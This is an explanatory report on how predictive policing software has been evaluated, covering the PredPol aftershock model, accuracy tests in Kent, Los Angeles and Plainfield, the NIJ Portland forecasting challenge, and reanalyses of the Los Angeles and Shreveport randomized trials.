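# What the evaluation record of predictive policing implies for AI in law enforcement

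## What is predictive policing, and how can one tell whether it works?

Predictive policing is the use of statistical models to estimate where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. In place-based predictive policing, software ranks small areas of a city by their risk of crime in a coming shift, day or month, and police send officers to the highest-ranked areas. In person-based predictive policing, which is rarer, police score or list individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering crime, then respond with measures such as warning visits, closer surveillance or offers of help from social services.

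People use the term "predictive policing" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Predictive Policing*, a 2013 guide for police departments from the US research organization RAND, also covers methods for working out who committed a past crime, which is closer to detective work. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on predictive policing in 2024. According to its proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the chair, David Weisburd, said the field had no clear shared definition. He added that police agencies had largely dropped the term, though they still used data to anticipate crime.

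Predictive policing most resembles hot spots policing, in which police, with or without software, concentrate on small areas where crime has already clustered. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, describe predictive policing as a version of hot spots policing in which new data can move the hot spots from one day to the next. The difference is small, since a forecast based on past crime will mostly point to places that have had a lot of it.

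### From crime maps to commercial software

*From Crime Mapping to Crime Forecasting* (2019), a history by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, begins with Balbi and Guerry, who mapped crime against education in France in 1829. The finding that mattered most for police came from Minneapolis, where Lawrence Sherman, Patrick Gartin and Michael Buerger analyzed 323,979 police calls from one year in the mid-1980s and found that half came from 3 percent of the possible locations. Hot spots policing grew out of that result. In the 1990s William Bratton, then head of New York's police, popularized Compstat, a system that used crime statistics to hold police managers to account. In 1997 the National Institute of Justice set up a center to train police in crime mapping.

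In 2008 Bratton, by then in Los Angeles, began working with federal officials on what they called predictive policing. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice funded seven police agencies to develop models, and it later paid for full programs in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, with RAND as evaluator. The call for proposals asked applicants to build in objective evaluation from the start, which was uncommon in the field. When RAND interviewed practitioners for the 2013 guide, very few had evaluated either their predictions or what officers did with them.

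Companies developed predictive policing software faster than evaluators tested it. The best-known product, PredPol, came out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. Its model was adapted from methods for forecasting earthquake aftershocks and marked boxes about 500 feet across on a map. The R Street Institute, a think tank, describes it as the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. News coverage at the time often implied that such software could foresee specific crimes, and an IBM advertisement showed a police officer reaching a convenience store just before the robber.

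Person-based programs developed during the same period. In Los Angeles, Operation LASER gave people points for things like gang affiliation or an arrest with a handgun, and police handed out pictures of the highest scorers. Chicago's Strategic Subject List drew on research showing that people with gun violence in their social circle are at higher risk of it themselves. The sociologist Sarah Brayne told the National Academies workshop that officers in both cities had discretion over what to do with the information.

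### From records to a change in crime

Every predictive policing program depends on a series of steps. A model uses police records of past crime to make a forecast, commanders send officers to the places or people the forecast identifies, the officers act, and crime may or may not change as a result. RAND's guide describes much the same process as a cycle, because offenders respond, conditions change and police have to collect new data. One of the "myths" the guide lists is that accurate predictions lead to major crime reductions by themselves.

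Place-based programs are meant to reduce crime mostly through deterrence. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) explains that visible police make potential offenders think they are more likely to be caught, so fewer of them take the opportunities for crime that a place offers. This can work without any arrests.

In an invented example, a city has 2,000 map boxes and 300 burglaries a month. The software flags 20 boxes, or 1% of the total. Without any special effort by the police, those boxes would have 30 burglaries next month. That is a good forecast, since 20 boxes picked at random would have about three.

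Now suppose the burglaries happen in the daytime, while residents are at work, but the money pays only for evening overtime. Officers patrol the right streets at the wrong hours and prevent no burglaries. The city fixes the hours, but the officers park on the main road and stop drivers with broken tail lights while the burglars keep using the alley behind the houses. The officers then start walking the alleys, and burglaries in the flagged boxes fall from 30 to 15. But the burglars have moved three streets over, and the city still has 300 burglaries. Criminologists call this displacement, the movement of crime to another place or time in response to policing.

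Suppose, finally, that the burglars give up instead of moving, and the month ends with 285 burglaries. The program has worked, but a police chief can't tell that from the city total, because a monthly count of around 300 varies by about 17 either way by chance alone.

The most familiar objection to policing small places is that it displaces crime to other locations. Researchers can test for this by counting crime in a buffer zone of a block or two around each target. The National Academies committee found that reviews of hot spots policing had consistently reported less crime at the hot spots without displacement, and that many studies had also seen crime fall nearby. It is less certain whether these findings apply to boxes that shift every day.

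What officers do on arrival is harder to determine, because a deployment log does not show how they acted or whether they trusted the prediction. To learn this, researchers rode along with officers assigned to predicted areas, as Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher report in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*.

### Compared with what?

The measured effect depends on the comparison condition, meaning what police did where the program was absent. In the invented city, an analyst with a map of last year's burglaries would also have picked 20 boxes, many of them the same ones, where perhaps 27 burglaries would occur. If patrol prevents half of the burglaries wherever officers go, the software prevents 15 burglaries a month compared with routine patrol, but only 1.5 a month compared with patrolling the analyst's hot spots.

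Both numbers are correct. The larger one shows whether sending officers to risky places helps, which was already fairly well understood from hot spots research. A department deciding whether the software is worth buying needs the smaller one, which is far harder to measure because an effect one tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as much data to detect.

Trials have differed in what they compared the forecasts with. In Shreveport, the comparison districts also ran special operations with overtime money, at hot spots from conventional crime maps, so the trial tested the forecast against the map. In Los Angeles, George Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm against the choices of human crime analysts. In Philadelphia, the comparison districts carried on as usual without the software, while some of the other districts got both forecasts and a patrol car to cover the forecast areas.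 A fall in crime in those districts could come from the car, the forecast or both.

Jerry Ratcliffe, who led the Philadelphia experiment, told the National Academies workshop that "the comparison point is not no policing." He argued that police have always guessed where trouble will come, and that for a long time they relied on a sergeant's hunch. That is a fair point, and it means the right comparison depends on what a force already does. A force that still relies on hunches should compare the software with routine patrol, but one with a competent analyst and a good map should ask what the software adds to those.

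Ideally, both groups of officers in a trial would use the same tactics with the same effort, and only the source of their hot spots would differ, as the RAND evaluators Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood recommended after their Shreveport study.

### Trials, near-trials and tests on old data

In a randomized trial, chance decides which places, days or people get the program. Researchers randomized police districts in Shreveport and Philadelphia, and days in Los Angeles. Random assignment makes other influences on crime, such as the weather or a prolific burglar's release from prison, as likely to affect the group with the program as the group without it.

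A quasi-experiment builds a comparison group without random assignment. Evaluators may compare zones where a department tried the software with zones where it did not. They may also compare people on a list with similar people off it, as *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) did for Chicago. Such studies can be careful and useful, but their weakness is that somebody chose who got the program, usually for a reason. If a chief brings in new software after an unusually bad year, crime will often fall the next year anyway, because such years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

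Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of place-based prediction and found that 155 had only tested algorithms on past data. Researchers can learn from such tests how much crime a forecast would have predicted, but not how police would use it or whether that would reduce crime, because no officers acted on the forecasts.

Evaluators also check implementation fidelity, or how closely officers followed the program. If a program shows no effect, the idea may be wrong, or the police may never have tried it properly. Shreveport's plan relied on monthly meetings where commanders would agree on a common strategy for the predicted hot spots, but the meetings did not take place. One command concentrated on people who broke local ordinances and another on truancy and drugs, and the monthly hours that officers put in fell by more than 60 percent over the trial.

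### What police records leave out

Most studies judge success by recorded crime, which is only the part of crime that appears in police files. It includes reported crime, which victims or witnesses bring to the police, and discovered crime, which officers find themselves. Drug dealing and other vice offenses seldom produce a complaint, as the historical chapter of *Proactive Policing* notes, so police have to look for them.

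Recorded crime can mislead evaluators when a program sends more police to an area. Imagine a street corner with 100 drug sales a week, where passing patrols record two. The forecast flags the corner, officers stand there every day, sales drop to 50, and the officers record ten. Actual crime has halved, but recorded crime has risen fivefold. An evaluator relying on arrests would conclude that the program had made things worse, and the same ten records would lead the model to flag the corner again.

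Burglary and car theft are safer measures because victims usually report them, which is one reason place-based trials often focus on property crime. But reporting still varies, since a resident who would not have phoned the police may mention a break-in to a passing officer, and some groups report crime more readily than others. The recorded time of an offense can also be wrong. RAND's guide gives the example of burglaries that cluster in the records between seven and eight in the morning, when owners arrive and discover what happened overnight.

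Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring something the police do not record. In Jersey City, New Jersey, trained observers watched a prostitution area, a drug market and the blocks around them for more than 6,000 periods of 20 minutes each and counted what they saw. Florence and colleagues (2011), one of the few field studies that passed Lee's screening, used hospital admissions for violence as well as police figures. Methods like these cost money, and most evaluations of predictive policing have relied on police data alone.

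### Reading a null result

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Small forecast areas and short trials make that very hard to reach, because most areas on most days have no crime to prevent. In Philadelphia, forecast areas had property crime on about one day in 30 in the comparison districts and one day in 75 in the districts with marked cars. This 60 percent difference was not statistically significant. Taylor and Ratcliffe put the power of the comparison at about 14 percent, so a trial of that design would miss a real effect of that size about six times in seven.

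A null result from a weak study is not evidence that a program had no effect, or that it had one the study missed, as a vendor might claim. Its meaning depends on how large an effect the study could have detected. In Shreveport, crime would have had to fall by about 30 percent for the study to detect it. The null result is therefore evidence against a much larger fall, but it does not rule out a fall of 10 percent.

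Criminologists have drawn too strong a conclusion from a weak experiment before. In the early 1970s, researchers in Kansas City varied the level of patrol across 15 police beats and found that it made little difference. Their finding helped persuade a generation of criminologists that police could do little about crime. The National Academies committee notes that 15 beats gave the study little statistical power, and that patrol spread over whole beats may have been too thin at the places that needed it. Sherman and Weisburd later ran an experiment on 110 small hot spots in Minneapolis, putting two to three times as much patrol into half of them. Calls for service there fell by 6 to 13 percent relative to the other half.

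## How do place forecasts work, and how much crime do they catch?

Forecasting software predicts how much crime will occur in each box on a map during the next shift, then ranks the boxes by that prediction. PredPol is the best product to study because the researchers behind it published their model and tested it against human analysts.

### The aftershock model

PredPol's aftershock model assumes that each crime raises the risk of more crime nearby, and that the extra risk fades with time. This suits burglary, since burglars often return to a house or street where they have already succeeded.

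The full name is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), describe the version they tried with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They divided each police district into boxes of 150 by 150 meters, about the size of a city block, and calculated a crime rate for each box:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

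Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The background rate, μ, is constant and depends on how much crime the box has had over the past year. The sum adds a temporary boost for each recent crime, where tᵢ is the time it happened. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the boost fades.

In an invented example, a box has a background rate of μ = 0.010 crimes a day, or one every hundred days. With θ = 0.3, ten crimes set off three more, and with ω = 0.1, each boost loses half its strength in about a week. A burglary two days ago adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.025. One ten days ago adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−1), or about 0.011. With the background rate, the total is 0.046 crimes a day, more than four times the background rate alone. If a month then passes without a crime, the rate drops to about 0.012.

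Nobody can see which crimes set off which others, so the software has to estimate μ, θ and ω from the records. It starts with guessed values and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime is an aftershock of an earlier one. If a burglary happened in the invented box today, there would be a 22 percent chance that it was a background crime (0.010 out of 0.046) and a 78 percent chance that one of the two earlier burglaries set it off. The software then uses these probabilities to recalculate μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

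Every day at 4 a.m. the system repeated this with the latest 365 days of records, ranked the boxes for each shift and put the top 20 on a map. Supervisors handed out printed copies at roll call. The system used only the date, time, type and address of past crimes.

The map shows the highest-ranked boxes, and a high background rate is often enough to put a box among them. A box with μ = 0.050 and no recent crime would rank above the invented box. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97 percent of the boxes on one day's list appeared again on the next day's, and 62 percent were still there a month later. So the software was mostly flagging long-standing hot spots. Only 27 percent of the boxes that the division's human analyst picked appeared again the next day.

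### The silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

If officers patrol the flagged boxes and deter crime there, the forecast will look less accurate than it is. Researchers avoid this problem with a silent test, in which they run the forecast without showing it to officers.

Mohler and colleagues compared a forecasting model with a police analyst for 58 days in early 2013 in two Kent districts, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. For each 12-hour shift, the model and the analyst each picked 20 boxes on the map per district. The analyst spent three to four hours a day on this and relied mainly on where known prolific offenders lived, worked and spent time. Officers saw neither set of boxes, so both methods were tested against the same crimes.

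The Southwest test was slightly less clean. It was part of a patrol trial that randomly assigned officers either the model's boxes or the analyst's each day, and the researchers scored each method on the 117 days when officers had the other method's map. The two methods were therefore scored on different days. Officers were also patrolling the other method's boxes during scoring, though only about 9 percent of the boxes overlapped. The analyst worked mostly from maps of the past week's crime.

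The table gives the share of target crimes, mainly burglary and vehicle crime, that fell inside the boxes. The last column is for a map that Mohler and colleagues made afterwards by counting the previous seven days' crimes in each box and flagging the 20 boxes with the most.

| District | Area flagged | Aftershock model | Human analyst | Seven-day count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
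| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The model caught more crimes than the analyst in all three districts, by margins that chance would not easily explain. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its advisory board, which is a reason to want an independent repeat. In Kent, though, the model and the analyst both committed to their boxes before the crimes happened. The gains were small in absolute terms. In Maidstone, the model caught 18 more crimes than the analyst over 58 days (60 versus 42).

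To judge whether 4.7 percent is a lot, one has to know how much ground the boxes covered. The predictive accuracy index (PAI) takes this into account. It is the share of crime caught in the flagged area divided by that area's share of the territory:

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

where n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N is all crimes, a is the flagged area and A is the whole territory. Boxes picked at random score about 1. For Southwest the index is 4.7 percent divided by 1.32 percent, or about 3.5, so a flagged box had three and a half times as much crime as an average one.

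The same model scored 85 in Maidstone, Kent, about 24 times its score in Southwest, but that does not mean it worked 24 times better there. Southwest covers 34 square kilometers of Los Angeles and Maidstone covers 393, presumably with a lot of countryside where there is little to steal. Any sensible map scores well in such a place, and the analyst's map scored 60. The index is useful for comparing two methods in the same district over the same period, but scores from different cities are very weak evidence of which software is better.

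The index also doesn't show how rarely target crimes occurred in the flagged boxes. Over the 117 days in Southwest, the software flagged 20 boxes for each of two daily shifts, or 4,680 in all. There were 46 crimes in them, so an officer who stayed in a flagged box for a full 12-hour shift would expect one target crime in about a hundred shifts. If the officer stayed for 20 minutes, and crime were equally likely at any time in the shift, about one visit in 3,700 would coincide with a crime.

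A forecast like this will almost never put an officer at the scene of a crime. It can still be useful if a short visit deters offenders after the officer has left, and the Los Angeles patrol trial tested whether short visits have that effect.

### The Plainfield check

In 2018 the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, had a contract with PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Officials later told The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, that they had rarely if ever used the forecasts to direct patrols. Plainfield had therefore accidentally run something close to a silent test.

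The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared those forecasts with the city's crime reports from late February to mid-December 2018. The reporters dropped the 129 forecasts whose boxes officers visited, which left 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the predicted shift, and to be generous they drew the boxes slightly larger than the company did. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 forecasts, under half a percent, were correct. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

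This rate can't be compared directly with the one in a hundred from the Southwest trial, so the difference doesn't show that the product did worse in ordinary use. In the trial, any target crime in a box counted as a success. The Markup also required the type to match, so a car theft in a box flagged for burglary was a miss.

Plainfield also had far less crime to find, and most of its low success rate comes from issuing so many forecasts for so few crimes. Police there recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, or little more than one a day, while the software issued 80 forecasts a day. Even if each crime had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4 percent. Southwest had about eight such crimes and 40 forecasts a day.

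The share of crime caught is a fairer measure. The Plainfield forecasts matched 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 percent. That is a higher share than in Southwest, but the software flagged twice as many boxes a day in Plainfield, a small city. The Markup judged the forecasts slightly better than throwing darts at a map. However, it did not calculate what share of the city the boxes covered, and without that figure nobody can tell how far above chance 10 percent is.

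The Markup's analysis still undermines the way companies sold this software. A police chief told that a product predicts crime would not have expected fewer than 1 in 100 of its forecasts to match a reported crime.

### Would a simple count do as well?

Both analysts in the silent tests did about as well as the seven-day count, a map that takes no skill to make. The differences could have been due to chance in all three districts, and in Southwest the count caught more crime than the analyst. So the analysts were not a very demanding standard, at least when they had to fill in 20 boxes every shift.

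The aftershock model clearly beat the seven-day count, but it used a full year of records. An average box in Southwest had about two target crimes a year, so most boxes have nothing to count in any given week. The obvious comparison is with a count of the whole past year, which an analyst could make in a spreadsheet. The model reduces to that count if θ is zero, meaning crimes have no aftershocks. Mohler and colleagues did not report that comparison, so we can't tell from their tests how much of the model's advantage came from the aftershocks and how much from using more data.

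In *Learning to rank spatio-temporal event hotspots* (2020), Mohler, Porter and colleagues made weekly forecasts for 150-meter boxes in Indianapolis, flagging about 0.4 percent of the city. For burglary, the aftershock model had a PAI of 30.4 and caught roughly 12 percent of crimes, while an ordinary regression on each box's weekly counts over the past year had a PAI of 25.5 and caught roughly 10 percent. For robbery, the regression was slightly ahead, at 69.7 against 68.3. On street crime in Portland, Oregon, the two models performed equally well. Mohler co-founded PredPol and had no motive to favor the regression, so this is fairly good evidence that the aftershock formula adds little to a careful use of past counts.

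The same study found larger gains from a new method. The researchers trained it to maximize the PAI directly and let it shift its boxes off the fixed grid to fit the streets. It scored 41.6 for burglary and 88.7 for robbery.

Some simple methods do badly, though. A smoothed heat map, a standard product of police mapping software, had a PAI of only 3.5 for burglary in Indianapolis. Maps like this depend heavily on settings such as how far to spread the influence of each crime and how much weight to give older ones. Lee, O and Eck built a method in Excel that looks for places with consistently high crime and then adjusts for recent months. *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting* reports high accuracy for it in Portland and Cincinnati.

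### The Portland forecasting challenge

In 2017 the National Institute of Justice ran an open competition that tested many methods on the same data. Entrants received five years of Portland police call records and had until February 28 to submit forecasts for periods of one week to three months, starting the next day. Nobody could tune a model to the results, because the crimes had not happened yet. Entrants could flag between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of the city, and the institute scored the forecasts in four categories: burglary, car theft, street crime and all calls.

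Joel Hunt of the National Institute of Justice reports in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* (2018) that none of the 62 algorithms did well in every category and period. He found that entrants got a higher predictive accuracy index (PAI) by using smaller boxes, and warns that a department could mistake a change in box size for an improvement in policing.

The organizers used a second measure that is less sensitive to this. It divides the number of crimes caught by the most that anyone could have caught with the same area. For all calls together, the best entry reached almost 0.9 out of a possible 1 in the one-week forecast. It found nearly the best boxes available because the same places stay busy over time.

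Burglary was very different. Portland had 20 burglaries in the test week. *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* (Mohler and Porter) describes one of the most successful entries, and the better of its two models caught one of the 20. Because the model had flagged so little ground, that one burglary gave it a PAI of 29.5. Over three months it caught 8 of 268. The National Institute of Justice listed eight joint winners for one of the one-week burglary prizes for small teams, probably because with so few burglaries only a few scores were possible. One of the eight was Koontz, who worked alone with the historical call records (*Analysis and Prediction of Call For Service Data*, 2017).

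*Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018) explains how another winning team got its results. The team's full model beat a heat map with conventional settings in 18 of 20 forecasts, with an average gain of 0.16 on the second measure. Removing the most complicated part and keeping only well-tuned smoothing of past crimes lowered the score by just 0.05. The team concluded that departments could get much of the available accuracy by tuning simple methods properly, and that many existing police maps were probably worse than they needed to be.

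### What deep learning has added

Researchers have since moved on to neural networks, which can combine crime records with many other kinds of data. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli, 2025) comes closest to what a patrol commander needs. It forecasts crime 12 hours ahead in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, using cells of 0.2 square kilometers, about nine times the size of a PredPol box. Its network uses crime records, census data and estimates, based on cellphone locations, of how many people visit shops, restaurants and other places.

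Their network flagged more than 65 percent of the cells in which a crime occurred, but fewer than one alarm in ten was correct. In Baltimore, about 2 cells in 100 have a crime in a given half-day, so a model with those results has to flag at least 13 cells in every 100. PredPol, by comparison, flagged 1.3 percent of Southwest. If a crime in a neighboring cell also counts as a success, about half of the network's alarms were correct, but each alarm then covers up to nine cells, or nearly two square kilometers.

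The network did better than three alternatives, including a standard logistic regression, which caught fewer than 30 percent of the cells with crime. The regression's alarms were right almost as often as the network's, however, so some of the network's advantage may come from raising more alarms. With two weeks of history, adding the cellphone data to a model that already had crime and census data improved the combined score by only about 2 percent. The researchers did not include an aftershock model because, they said, a fair comparison would need a more elaborate network.

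Other recent work is harder to connect to policing. *Crime Forecasting* (2025) applies deep learning to daily crime counts in Philadelphia, but its cells are five kilometers across, large enough to hold about 1,100 PredPol boxes each. One of those cells had 39 crimes on the first day of 2021. Forecasting the count for such a large area is much easier than predicting which street will have a burglary tonight, and much less useful to a patrol officer. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also describes models that use social media posts, and others that train simulated patrols by rewarding them for being where a crime happens.

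### Why rare crimes are hard to forecast

Southwest had about eight target crimes a day, so even with perfect foresight, roughly 32 of the 40 boxes chosen each day would have had no target crime.

Real forecasters can at best estimate each box's rate correctly, and a rate is only an average. The invented box from earlier had two recent burglaries and a rate of 0.046 crimes a day. Even if that rate were exactly right, the box would have no crime on about 95 days in 100.

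Estimating a box's crime rate is difficult too. A box with crime at the same rate as the flagged boxes in Southwest would have about seven crimes a year. Chance alone moves a count of seven up or down by nearly three, so a year of records can't reliably separate a box whose true average is seven from one whose average is five. An analyst could use more years, but older records are a worse guide because shops close, residents move and burglars go to prison.

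Modelers know that most of the counts in their data are zero. *Harnessing Rich Multi-Modal Data for Spatial-Temporal Homophily-Embedded Graph Learning* (2025), which forecasts both crime and car crashes, includes a separate term for the probability that nothing happens. The term makes the estimates more realistic but adds no information about where the next crime will be.

Forecasts are more accurate for larger boxes and longer periods, which contain more crimes, but they leave officers with more ground to cover and less idea of when to be there. But in the Portland challenge, the best burglary scores hardly improved as the forecast period grew from one week to three months. Flaxman and colleagues took this as a sign, though not proof, that there may be a limit to how well anyone can forecast rare crimes from this kind of data. Mohler and Porter are more hopeful that pedestrian counts and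 street images will improve forecasts, and they may be right, since these would show street conditions that crime records miss.

Only a very large improvement in the forecasts would change what officers experience. A model that caught 50% more crime than PredPol's did in Southwest would catch only about one and a half crimes per hundred flagged boxes, up from about one.

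## What did the randomized trials find?

Researchers ran randomized trials of place-based predictive policing in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2013, in Shreveport in 2012, and in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016. Taylor and Ratcliffe counted fewer than a handful of randomized trials by 2020, and *Predictive Policing in a Developing Country* (2022) has since reported two more, both from outside the United States.

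### Los Angeles: software against analysts

The Los Angeles trial is the best known. Official summaries of what works in policing still cite its main result, a 7.4 percent fall in crime.

Most hot spots trials randomly assign half of a fixed list of places to extra patrol. Mohler and colleagues randomized days instead, because the forecast locations could change daily. In three police divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, the aftershock model and a crime analyst each produced a map for the coming 24 hours. Once both maps were ready, a random number generator determined which one officers received. The maps looked the same apart from the positions of the boxes, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers had instructions to "get in the box" whenever they had time and to use whatever tactics they thought best. Over 510 days, officers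 received the model's map 249 times and the analyst's 261 times.

This design controls for differences between squads and neighborhoods, because the same officers policed the same streets on both kinds of day. Mohler and colleagues also counted crime across each whole division, so the total included any crime that moved to other streets within the division.

A weakness of randomizing by day is that one day's patrols can affect crime on the next. If patrols directed by the software on Tuesday deter a burglar until Thursday, the analyst assigned to Wednesday gets credit for the effect, and the two methods look more alike than they are. Mohler and colleagues thought this would matter little, citing evidence that the effect of a patrol fades within about two hours.

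### Where the 7.4 percent comes from

Most people who read the headline would assume that crime was 7.4 percent lower on software days than on analyst days. In fact the number comes from a different calculation. Officers logged the time on their car computers whenever they entered or left a box, and Mohler and colleagues checked whether crime was lower on days when officers had spent more minutes in the boxes. For the software days they fitted this line:

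crimes per day = μ − 0.000978 × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is the expected number of crimes in a division with no patrol in the boxes. The slope means that an extra 1,000 minutes of patrol is associated with about one fewer crime.

Officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each of 20 boxes, or 620 minutes in total. Multiplying that by the slope gives 0.61 fewer crimes a day, or about the 4.3 a week that Mohler and colleagues report. They estimated that an average division would have 58.17 crimes a week without any patrol in the boxes, so the estimated reduction is 7.4 percent.

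The comparison is therefore with a hypothetical week in which no officer used spare time to visit a box. On analyst days the slope was −0.000466, a bit less than half as steep as on software days, which implies a fall in crime of about 3.5 percent for the same patrol time. Even if both lines are right, the software adds about four percentage points to the reduction officers achieve with the analyst's map. Mohler and colleagues also projected that using the software across Los Angeles would save society $17.3 million a year compared with no patrol. The matching figure for the analysts' maps was $8.2 million.

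In the Los Angeles trial, about 620 minutes of patrol based on the software's predictions reduced crime by 7.4 percent compared with no patrol. The difference between the software and the analysts was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a register of program ratings run by the US Department of Justice, rates the program "Promising" and misreports these results. Its summary gives the 7.4 percent as the reduction per thousand minutes of patrol compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps, and describes that difference as statistically significant.

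*Micro Places*, from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University, lists the trial as very rigorous and the program as effective. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* repeats the 7.4 percent figure, but its title wrongly suggests that the analysts were the baseline.

### Does the Los Angeles result hold up?

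The map for each day was chosen at random, so the simplest test is to compare crime on the two kinds of day. Mohler and colleagues did not report that comparison, but they published the totals needed to make it. On days when officers had the software's map, the three divisions recorded 1,938 target crimes, or 7.8 per division per day. On days when officers had the analyst's map, they recorded 2,015, or 7.7 per division per day.

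The analyst total is slightly too low, because it leaves out some Southwest shifts on which the analyst placed fewer than 20 boxes. The tables for the silent test give the full Southwest count for those days, 986 crimes instead of 936. With those 50 crimes restored, the daily rates look like this:

| Division | Software days | Crimes per software day | Analyst days | Crimes per analyst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
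| Foothill | 62 | 5.6 | 62 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.7 | 82 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.4 | 117 | 8.4 |

Within divisions, crime was about 1 percent lower on software days than on analyst days. If daily counts vary no more than chance would produce, the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 percent lower to 5 percent higher. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' maps did, but a small advantage remains possible, including the four points that the two slopes imply.

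The difference between the software and analyst slopes is within what chance could produce. The gap is 0.00051 crimes per minute, and its standard error, which combines the errors of the two estimates, is 0.00067. A gap at least that large would appear more than four times in ten even if the two maps worked equally well. Mohler and colleagues report that the software slope was statistically significant and the analyst slope was not, but this doesn't establish a difference between them, because one estimate can fall just inside the significance threshold and another just outside it while both are compatible with the same true value.

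The lines also start at different levels. In Southwest, with no patrol, the software line is at 9.12 crimes a day and the analyst line is at 8.79. At an average day's patrol, both are at about 8.5.

A deeper problem with reading either slope as an effect of patrol is that the trial randomized the map but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers visited boxes when they had time, and Mohler and colleagues note that the pattern of stop lengths suggests stops usually ended when the next call for service came in. On days with many burglaries, officers are busy taking reports and have less time for the boxes. A plot of crime against patrol minutes will therefore slope downward even if the patrols prevent nothing. Patrol time also rose over the course of the trial in Foothill and Southwest, and the regression had no term for the date, so any decline in crime over those months would look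 like an effect of patrol too.

Busy days should distort both slopes equally, so a steeper slope on software days would still be evidence of an effect. But the case for the software then depends entirely on the difference between the slopes, which is well within chance.

The regression estimate that patrol prevented about 0.6 crimes a day in an average division can also be checked against the number of crimes inside the boxes. In the Southwest silent test, the software's boxes had 46 crimes in 117 days, or 0.39 a day, so preventing all of them would not have reached 0.6. Over the 117 days when officers did patrol the boxes, 38 crimes occurred in them, a drop of 0.07 a day, which could easily be chance. The rest of the estimated reduction would have to come from crimes prevented outside the boxes.

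A spillover about eight times the size of the effect inside the boxes is hard to believe, and a much more ordinary explanation is that patrols are shorter on busy days. Some spillover is still plausible, as the hot spots research suggests. Mohler and colleagues describe an offender who sees an officer, lies low for a few hours, then sees another officer nearby and lies low for longer.

Five of the seven researchers had the ties to PredPol described earlier, and the other two worked for the police forces in Los Angeles and Kent. Those ties are a reason to read the main result carefully, but the researchers also published everything needed to check it. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the Los Angeles police's inspector general later concluded that there was too little data to show PredPol reduced crime.

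### Shreveport: a forecast against a crime map

Shreveport's police already sent officers to clusters of property crime after they appeared, and in 2012 they tried sending officers before the crimes happened. The department's own analysts built a regression that estimated the probability of at least one property crime in the coming month in each 400-by-400-foot square. It used recent crime, vandalism, disorder calls, juvenile arrests and whether people on probation or parole lived in the square. Maps showed squares with a probability of 40 to 60 percent in orange and anything higher in red.

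The model overestimated the risk of crime in its red squares. When the analysts checked it on the second half of 2011, only 25 percent of those squares had a crime in a given month. The colored squares together contained 48 percent of property crime, so the predictions were still useful for deciding where to send a patrol car.

Six of the city's 13 districts took part for 29 weeks, from June to December 2012. Four had high crime and two had medium crime, and half of each group was randomly assigned to use the forecast. The other three districts spent their overtime on hot spots from ordinary maps. RAND's evaluators found that property crime fell from the same seven months of the previous year by about 40 crimes per district where police used the forecast and by about 24 where they used the map.

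The difference of 16 crimes has a standard error of 53.6, which is consistent with anything from about 120 fewer crimes to 90 more. The district had around 350 property crimes over seven months, so the trial provides little evidence about the size or direction of the effect.

In the program's first months, from June to September, property crime in the two forecast districts that shared a commander ran 35 percent below their comparison districts, a statistically significant drop. The third forecast district, under a different commander, had no such decline. Overtime for the program then dropped from more than 1,100 hours in August to 410 in September, as officers fell ill, took leave or chose other overtime. By November, crime was about 20 percent higher than a year before in the forecast districts and 22 percent lower in the comparison districts.

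RAND's evaluators advise against concluding that the program worked until the police stopped carrying it out, and their reasons are good. They ran 18 tests on the same data, so a few significant results would appear by chance, although the early fall in these two districts survived a correction for this. The crime trends of the two groups of districts had also diverged by as much several times in the previous five years, when no program was running. September, one of the strongest months for the forecast districts, came after the hours had fallen sharply.

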